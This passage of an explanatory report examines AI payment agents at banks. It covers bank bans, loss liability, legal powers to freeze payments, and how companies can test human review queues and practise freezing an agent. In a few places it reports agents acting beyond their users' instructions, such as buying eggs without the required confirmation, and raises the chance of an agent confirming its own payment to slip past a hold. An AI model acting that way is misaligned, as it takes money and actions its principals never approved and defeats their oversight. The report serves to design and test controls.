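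The evidence that agents have misbehaved inside accounts is thinner. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some agents attempted actions apparently independent of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley also blocks outside agents, but a person familiar with the matter said the bank hadn't seen any rogue ones. But a bank can act before a large theft occurs, and difficulty identifying agents would be a problem even if none had misbehaved.

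Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to wherever it earns the most. According to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited by Albu, American checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

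The same figures give customers a reason to want the freedom to delegate. Someone with $20,000 in a checking account earns $20 a year at 0.1% and would earn $660 at 3.3%. Most people don't move their money every time rates change, but an agent could. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but also that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, a TechRadar column, raises concerns about rogue agents but expresses hope that banks will stop short of a full ban.

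Security and commercial motives both favour a ban, so the ban doesn't show which matters more. Banks' treatment of transfers to a customer's own savings account at another bank would be more informative, because these carry less risk of theft than payments to strangers but still take deposits away. A bank worried only about theft could allow them first, so allowing them last would suggest that it wants to keep deposits. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, which suggests that it objects more to outside agents moving the money than to automation itself.

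A total ban may also make agents harder to control. Customers who want an agent to pay bills may keep sharing their passwords, and then the bank can't freeze the agent without locking out the customer. If the bank issued a separate credential with a spending cap, it could revoke that credential alone.

European law gives banks less freedom to refuse. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank has to let a licensed payment service start payments from a customer's online account if the customer consents, though the customer normally still has to authenticate the payment. The bank can refuse a particular provider for objective, documented reasons linked to fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the refusal to its regulator. An agent company without a licence has no right to start payments this way. In the United States, the consumer regulator is moving to let banks charge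 other companies for customers' data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). These fees could make even agents that only read account data more expensive.

### Who bears the loss

Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. The limit for a stolen card is $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and generally $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement can lose more.

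The protection covers only "unauthorised" transfers. If a customer gives a card or password to another person, the rule treats that person's transfers as authorised, even if they exceed the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, warns that the limit on customers' losses may therefore not apply when agents are involved.

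| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| An agent service with the customer's password buys something the customer didn't want | The customer bears the loss |
| The same, after the customer told the bank to stop accepting the service | The bank bears the loss |
| A thief steals the password from the agent service | Disputed, since the customer never gave the password to the thief |
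| An agent on the customer's own laptop exceeds its instructions | Unclear, since software is not a "person" under the rule |

Banks have tried to settle the disputed cases by contract. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026) reports that Citigroup's new terms let the bank treat a transfer as authorised if an agent exposed the customer's login and a thief used it. Five other large banks have moved to limit their responsibility. Similar terms already existed for services that download account data. A sample clause collected by Law Insider makes any service that has the customer's login "your agent (not ours)".

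Courts may not enforce such terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E is based, bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. If a court decides that the thief's transfer was unauthorised, the bank can't use its contract to make the customer pay. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation. California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

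For now, a consumer who freezes an agent should also tell the bank, in writing, that the agent no longer has permission. Mark reports that banks tell customers in their terms to keep written proof of this. Without that notice, the customer may have to pay for anything the agent does after a failed freeze.

Companies have less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers. For most business transfers, American state law makes the company bear the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. If the example company's agent sends the $900 using valid credentials, the company will probably bear the loss, so it has the strongest reason to pay for good controls.

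The firm that runs or developed the agent might also be liable. Denton describes a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for the confirmation its safeguards were supposed to require. Legal scholars have discussed holding the user responsible as the agent's principal, the developer as the maker of a defective product, or the platform that hosts the agent. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money an agent spent by mistake, so the user would have to rely on the contract or national law.

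### Duties to stop and powers to delay

No single law requires a freeze for every payment agent. The duties depend on what the agent does.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires or allows | Whether it covers payment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A way for a person to stop the system safely | Usually not |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with access to a stock market | Automatic limits that block bad orders | Only orders sent to the market |
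| EU Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders | Only trading |
| UK payment rules, amended in 2024 | Banks and other payment firms | A delay of up to four business days | If the firm suspects fraud by someone else |
| Singapore's rules on drained accounts | Large retail banks | A hold of at least 24 hours, or a refusal | If the account and the transfers meet the thresholds |

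Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to provide a freeze. A provider has to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure, override its output, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging consumers' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not paying bills, so an agent that only pays invoices normally falls outside Article 14. It would be covered if it also decided which consumers get credit. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

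The rules for trading are older and more specific. The US market access rule, 15c3-5, requires a broker to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must generally keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading agent can't switch them off and the broker can't rely on the agent's software to apply them. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's fault occurred, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

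The EU requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue at once. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A company that runs several payment agents would benefit from the same kind of record for its payments, because it could then freeze one agent without stopping the others.

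British and Singaporean rules let banks slow ordinary payments. Since October 2024, a British bank may delay a sterling payment within the UK if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by somebody other than the payer. It must have those grounds by the end of the next business day after it receives the order, and it can delay the payment until the end of the fourth, so a payment ordered on Monday can be held until the end of Friday. This power covers the packaging fraud but not an agent that pays an honest supplier twice, because nobody has committed a fraud.

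Since October 2025, large retail banks in Singapore have held or refused digital transfers that would take more than half the balance out of an account within 24 hours, if the account holds at least S$50,000. An attacker who controlled an agent could avoid the rule by taking S$29,000 from an account with S$60,000 on the first day. The remaining S$31,000 would then be below the rule's threshold, though the bank's other fraud checks would still apply. Some holds end when the customer confirms the transfer. An agent that can read the customer's messages or use the banking app might confirm its own payment, so the confirmation has to reach a person through a channel the agent can't use.

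Regulators have said less about agents specifically. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority. It suggests that firms consider where a person should step in and how to record and restrict an agent's actions. This guidance doesn't create a new duty to install a freeze. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that also cover agents. According to Albu, American regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials believe the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent.

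### When a freeze is wrong

Bank of America's handling of unemployment benefits shows how much harm an automated freeze can do. During the pandemic, the bank, which ran prepaid cards for these benefits in several states, replaced proper fraud investigations with an automated filter that froze accounts based on a few simple flags. Many people with genuine claims lost access to money they needed for rent and food, and struggled to get their accounts unfrozen. In 2022, two federal regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million and ordered it to compensate customers.

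A wrongful freeze of a company's agent would do a different kind of harm. If the company's bank blocked the agent in the example at 9 a.m. and took a full working day to respond, 2,000 payments worth $800,000 would be late. The direct cost might only be late fees, but a small supplier waiting for its money could miss its own payroll. The supplier has no contract with the bank that made the mistake.

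Rules on notice and compensation vary by jurisdiction. A British bank that delays a payment under the 2024 power must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what the customer can do, unless doing so would be unlawful. It must also cover any interest and charges the customer owes because of the delay, but that wouldn't compensate the company for losing a discount or a supplier's credit. Under EU law, a bank that blocks a card or other payment instrument normally has to inform the customer before or immediately after the block, and must lift the block once the reason for it has gone. In the United States, a bank can be liable for failing to make a consumer's transfer, but only if the account's terms required it to. Terms that let the bank block agents would therefore weaken the customer's claim.

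Who pays for each kind of mistake affects how often banks freeze. Holding a payment makes sense if

chance of fraud × loss from fraud > chance that the payment is good × cost of a wrongful hold

Suppose a fraudulent payment loses $1,000 and wrongly holding a good one costs the customer $10. Counting both costs, a hold is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 1%. If the bank has to refund fraud but pays only $1 to handle a complaint about a wrongful hold, it will hold payments with a chance of fraud above about 0.1%. If one in 500 of the agent's payments were fraudulent, the bank would hold a payment of average risk, although nearly all of these holds would cost more than they saved.

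A bank gains almost nothing financially by holding a suspicious payment if the customer bears the fraud loss, as the new American terms provide in some cases. The terms could therefore give banks less reason to build a precise freeze for agents and more reason to exclude agents altogether. If banks had to pay something both when they let a fraudulent payment through and when they held a legitimate one, their choices would be closer to those that cost customers least.

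Stablecoin issuers have more discretion than banks. Their terms usually let them freeze tokens on their own judgement, and the holder may have no account with the issuer and nobody to contact. In 2025, Riverstone Consultancy sued Tether, the issuer of USDT, for freezing about $45 million of Riverstone's tokens at the request of Bulgarian police. Riverstone argued that the request hadn't followed the proper legal procedure. A holder with $900 of frozen tokens couldn't afford to bring such a case.

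The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law that takes effect by January 18, 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. These safeguards don't automatically extend to freezes that an issuer imposes under its own terms.

Issuers and banks need some discretion to freeze money quickly, because a thief can empty a wallet long before a court responds. But that discretion doesn't have to let them keep the money frozen for months. A law or contract could allow a freeze of, say, 72 hours on reasonable suspicion, and require an independent review or a court order to extend it.

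Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists on paying. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. They can allow withdrawals for living expenses. The account holder can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, which means the police review their own orders.

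A bank that freezes an agent could follow the same pattern with a more independent reviewer. The bank should tell a named person at the company which payments it has stopped, why, until when and what evidence it needs to release them. Someone who didn't order the freeze should hear the appeal within a business day. The staff's own credentials should keep working during the freeze, unless the bank suspects that the attacker has those too. The bank may have to withhold its reasons during a criminal investigation, but it can still give the company a date for the next review.

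## Testing review and freezing together

A review queue can look busy and up to date even when reviewers approve everything. Until somebody uses it, a freeze that would fail looks the same as one that would work. Routine figures reveal some of these problems, but to find the rest, a company has to plant errors in its queue and practise freezing its agent.

### Five figures from the queue

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, list figures that can show whether reviewers are overloaded. They warn that reviewers can stop checking properly long before a serious error gets through. In the worked example, three reviewers handle 300 held payments a day, and the main figures might look like this:

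| Measure | A bad reading | What a good reading can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age: how long payments have been waiting | The oldest has waited an hour, when the mean is 7 minutes | Reviewers who approve without reading, or a broken rule that no longer fills the queue |
| Approvals per hour | One reviewer approves 40, when five-minute checks allow 12 | A burst of quick approvals before lunch, averaged with slower work |
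| Time spent per case | A median of 10 seconds | A page left open while the reviewer does something else |
| Override rate: the share of proposals that reviewers refuse or change | No refusals in a week, when about 15 wrong payments arrive | Refusals of good payments |
| Seeded-error detection | Reviewers catch 4 of 10 planted errors | Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones |

The override rate is especially easy to misread because it counts refusals of good and wrong payments alike. Of the week's 1,500 held payments, one team might refuse 10 of the 15 wrong ones and no good ones. Another team that refused 2 wrong ones and 15 good ones would have a higher override rate, with 17 refusals instead of 10, even though it caught fewer wrong payments and blocked more good ones.

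Reid and colleagues also track the escalation rate, which is 15% in the example. If it fell to 5% overnight, the rule that holds payments might have broken, or the agent might have started splitting large payments.

Rechecking approved payments can find errors that these figures miss. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that some trading firms randomly recheck alerts that staff have closed. In the example, though, only about one in 300 approved payments is wrong, so someone who rechecked six a day would find an error roughly every 50 days. Planting errors in the review queue shows much sooner whether reviewers catch them.

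### A limit on each reviewer's load

Reid and colleagues advise companies to set the maximum number of cases a reviewer can handle properly in each period, for each level of risk. If cases exceed that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Suppose the limit is 10 cases an hour for each of the three reviewers, and 35 start arriving every hour. The software has to slow the agent until only 30 arrive, pause another agent that orders office supplies, or call in a fourth reviewer. Under the rule, the company can't rush its reviewers or release held payments unread. Software should apply the rule automatically, since a manager with late invoices has a reason to delay it.

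The time each check takes gives only an upper bound on this limit, because reviewers may lose focus before they run out of time. If reviewers catch far fewer planted errors after their 50th case of the day, the limit should be 50. The 300 cases in the example would then need six reviewers, even though three would have enough hours to check them all.

### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, the company puts a known bad payment in the queue and records whether a reviewer catches it. If reviewers catch a share *r* of such payments, the chance that they catch all of *n* is

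*r*<sup>*n*</sup>

Reviewers who catch exactly 90% of errors have a 5.2% chance of catching every error in a test with 28 and a 4.7% chance in a test with 29. A company whose reviewers catch all 29 can therefore be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. One of NASA's standard tests of inspection methods uses the same arithmetic and requires 29 flawed specimens.

The test takes ten working days at three seeded cases a day. The extra cases raise the mean wait in the example by about half a minute.

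The company should decide on the number of cases beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until its reviewers pass, it will eventually pass a weak team by luck. A test that allows one miss needs 46 cases, and one that allows two needs 61.

Good teams often fail the 29-case test too. Reviewers who catch 95% of cases have only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so one miss doesn't prove that they catch fewer than 90%. Poor performance can be detected with fewer cases. If reviewers miss five of the first nine, the company can stop and look for the cause, because a team that catches 90% would miss that many less than once in 1,000 tests.

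A pass applies to the team as a whole, so a team with two careful reviewers and one careless one can still pass. Testing each of the three with 29 cases takes 87 cases, or 29 working days.

It also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. AFGROW's handbook on damage-tolerant design explains that very large cracks reveal little in tests of crack inspection because inspectors nearly always find them. It also notes that inspecting one crack many times shows how often people find that crack, but not how detection varies between cracks. Similarly, a test with 29 copies of an obvious duplicate invoice would not show how often reviewers catch a changed account number. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a test needs items of varied difficulty to separate the best performers from the worst.

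Past mistakes and near misses make good test cases, with the dates and amounts changed. Reid and colleagues suggest giving these cases to people with plenty of time, then comparing their results with those of reviewers under a normal workload. If the unhurried reviewers catch 27 of 30 and the busy ones catch 18, the reviewers need a lighter workload. If both groups catch 18, the review screen probably lacks the necessary evidence.

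The payment software has to cancel every seeded payment, even if a reviewer approves it, so each one needs a marker that neither the reviewers nor the agent can see. Someone should also be ready to answer if a careful reviewer phones the supplier to ask about an invoice that doesn't exist.

### Tests that reviewers recognise

People may work more carefully when they know a case is a test. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that forensic analysts may behave differently in tests they know about, which can inflate their accuracy. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* cites anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work to concentrate on test samples. A laboratory may also analyse a test sample several times and report the average, even though it would analyse a real sample only once.

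The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its tests as ordinary cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that staff first studied how evidence reaches each section, so that the test cases would arrive the same way. Tests that arrive this way also check the steps before and after the analyst's work. A company can do the same by sending a false invoice to the address where its agent receives real ones. The test then covers the agent and the rule that holds payments, as well as the reviewer.

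Airport screeners know that their machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, but not when. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. They then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of a bag.

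Screeners may recognise a fake image as fake, so the 88% could overstate how well they find real weapons. Reviewers could also recognise a seeded invoice if it came from an unknown supplier for exactly $5,000. Copying a real invoice and changing one fact is safer. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, which is fairer to them and may keep them alert, but they shouldn't be able to tell which cases are planted.

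Planted cases can also improve detection, at least of similar errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. In an experiment with 81 participants, adding displays that contained a target raised detection from 69% to 74%. Detection rose from 71% to 79% for the letter that appeared in 80% of the added displays. For the other letter, it rose from 67% to 70%, a difference that could be chance. By analogy, planting only duplicate payments might teach reviewers to look for duplicates but do little to help them catch changed bank details.

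Three seeded cases a day probably wouldn't help much in this way, so their main benefit is the measurement. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the added displays raised the share that contained a target from 10% to 25%. Three seeds raise the share of bad payments in the example's queue from 1% to 2%. Reaching 25% would take 96 seeds a day, which would add eight hours of review.

Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss. The evidence for it is mixed, since participants who received feedback did better overall but didn't gain significantly more from the added displays. Feedback takes little effort to give, though, and doesn't spoil the measurement if it comes after the decision.

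### Practising a freeze

Official requirements to test a freeze exist mainly for algorithmic trading. The PRA (2018) expects British firms to assess periodically whether their kill switches work and how quickly they take effect. The written procedure for using them has to cover outstanding orders and name the people who may restart trading.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also applies in Britain in amended form, requires firms to stress test their trading systems and controls, including the kill function, every year. They must test at twice their highest volume of the past six months, without affecting live systems. They must also check periodically that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

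Firms may need to test more often than that. The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, advises firms to consider retesting after a change to kill-switch logic, alert triggers or an outside provider. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

A company whose agent only pays invoices can borrow these ideas. It could set up a test agent that uses the same software and banks as the real one but has its own card and account, with a few dollars in it. At a time that only the organiser knows, the agent starts sending $1 payments that match no order to accounts the company controls. It uses every payment method and a sub-agent. The person on duty has to notice and order a freeze in the usual way. An invented drill might go like this:

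| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The first faulty payment goes out |
| 2:25 | A clerk notices |
| 2:33 | The clerk orders a freeze |
| 2:34 | The last instant transfer leaves |
| 2:48 | The card issuer approves the last card payment |
| 3:20 | Staff find a sub-agent still proposing payments and stop it |
| 4:30 | The agent restarts |

The latency is 48 minutes, because card payments continued for 14 minutes after the instant transfers stopped. At the real agent's pace, those 14 minutes would cost about $4,700. The company would miss this if it looked only at its own software, so it should take the times from the bank's and issuer's records. ESMA (2017) doesn't require trading firms to have a single button that stops everything. A firm with several buttons should time how long it takes to press them all.

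Reid and colleagues describe this failure, in which a sub-agent keeps running after a freeze. They recommend that a stop order pass automatically from an agent to its sub-agents, and that every sub-agent shut down by itself after a set time. With a 30-minute time limit, and no way to start a replacement after the freeze, the sub-agent that kept running would have stopped by 3:03.

The restart was complete almost two hours after the freeze order. A freeze of that length on the real agent would have delayed about 390 payments, so the drill should also check whether staff could pay the urgent ones by hand.

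A few drills can find faults but can't establish that a freeze is reliable. Four successful drills show with 95% confidence only that the freeze works at least 47% of the time, by the same calculation as for seeded cases. Software could freeze the test agent every morning and reach 29 successes in six weeks. That would test the command and the connections to the banks, but not whether a clerk notices a problem or can find the button.

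The test agent may also differ from the real one. The PRA expects firms to document important differences between their test and live systems. Freezing the real agent for an hour once a year would reveal some undocumented differences and, by the earlier estimate, cost about $300.

### Which improvement saves the most

In the example, 3 of the 4 wrong payments a day reach review. If reviewers catch 13.6% of those 3, the rate of Anthropic's testers, they stop about 0.4 a day. At 89%, the rate of Anthropic's classifier, the company would stop about 2.7 a day. The company should replace both rates with its own results once it has run seeded tests.

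Reviewing more payments helps little when reviewers miss most of the wrong ones. At a 13.6% catch rate, holding all 2,000 payments for review would stop 0.5 wrong payments a day instead of 0.4, and would take 17 reviewers. At an 89% catch rate, it would stop 3.6 instead of 2.7.

The other wrong payments go out unless a cap, a delay or a freeze stops them. These controls do little against a single error that looks like a normal payment, but they limit the loss when there are many errors.

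Suppose the three wrong payments that reach review average $1,500, the fourth is $300, and the company recovers nothing. A year has 250 working days. The faulty update is the one from the earlier example, which a freeze stops after 45 minutes. The hijacker has the agent's allowance of $100,000 an hour. Both produce only payments below the $1,000 review limit.

| Change | Ordinary errors in a year | One faulty update | One hijacking, at most |
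|---|---|---|---|
| None, with 13.6% caught in review | $1,047,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Review catches 89% | $199,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| A 30-minute delay before payments leave | $1,047,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Staff notice in 10 minutes instead of 30 | $1,047,000 | $33,300 | $200,000 |
| The delay and faster noticing together | $1,047,000 | $0 | $0 |
| A $5,000 hourly cap on payments to new payees | $1,047,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

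Better review saves by far the most, about $848,000 a year. The delay would save as much only if the company had 21 faulty updates a year. But better review does nothing about payments that are never sent to review. The delay and faster noticing work best together, because the latency is then shorter than the delay. The cap limits losses from a hijacker who has to send money to a new account, but not from the faulty update, which pays existing suppliers.

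The ranking depends heavily on how much money the company can get back. If honest suppliers returned nine-tenths of the ordinary overpayments, better review would save only about $85,000 a year. One hijacking could cost more than twice that, so the company should then start with the cap.

Good reviewers can also shorten a freeze's latency. Suppose a fault affects payments above $1,000, so that 30 bad cases an hour reach the queue, and the software freezes the agent after three refusals for the same reason. At an 89% catch rate, enough bad cases for three refusals arrive in about 7 minutes, and waiting and review add to that time. At 13.6%, they take about 44 minutes to arrive, which is longer than the clerk in the example needs to notice the fault. These estimates assume that reviewers judge each case independently, but reviewers who misunderstand the fault may approve every bad case.

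### When the queue and the freeze fail together

A review queue and a freeze protect much less if the same fault can disable both. Suppose each fails in 10% of serious incidents. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in 1% of incidents. If half of each control's failures come from the same broken data feed, both fail in about 5%.

| What both controls use | How both can fail | A separate safeguard |
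|---|---|---|
| Purchase-order records | Reviewers and the circuit breaker both accept a cancelled order | Someone compares the bank balance with the budget |
| One phone app for alerts | Nobody sees the held payments or the alarm | An automatic call to a second person |
| One login system | Reviewers can't refuse payments and staff can't order a freeze | The bank's emergency number |
| One AI model | The model misses the same error in both checks | Fixed rules in ordinary code |

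Review and freezing can also fail together because they depend on the same person. If the accounts manager is the only person who can approve payments or freeze the agent, neither control works while the manager is away. Even when present, the manager may hesitate to freeze an agent over payments they approved an hour earlier.

Under the EU regulation, the trader in charge and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader must both watch trading as it happens. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk doesn't count as independent of its traders. For payments, someone outside the accounts team should get the alerts directly and be able to order a freeze.

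If a reviewer can raise the agent's hourly cap from the approval screen, one mistaken click can defeat both the review and the cap. Many of the firms the FCA reviewed enforce their limits on an internal server, so an order that breaches a limit can't leave the firm.

A company can find weaknesses shared by the queue and the freeze by adapting the inventory of controls that the PRA expects of trading firms. For each control, the inventory lists who gets the alerts, who may change the settings, where the control sits in the system and which other controls it depends on. Any person or database listed for both the queue and the freeze needs a backup. Every control also needs a clear owner, and the FCA found that ownership was unclear at some firms.

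The list shows only known dependencies. Reid and colleagues recommend breaking parts of a system on purpose, for example by delaying responses or making a sub-agent unavailable. In a copy of its payment system, the company could switch off the purchase-order database while the test agent is running. The queue should hold every payment it can't check, and staff should still be able to freeze the agent. Running the same drill at 9 p.m. on a Saturday would show whether anyone answers the alert.
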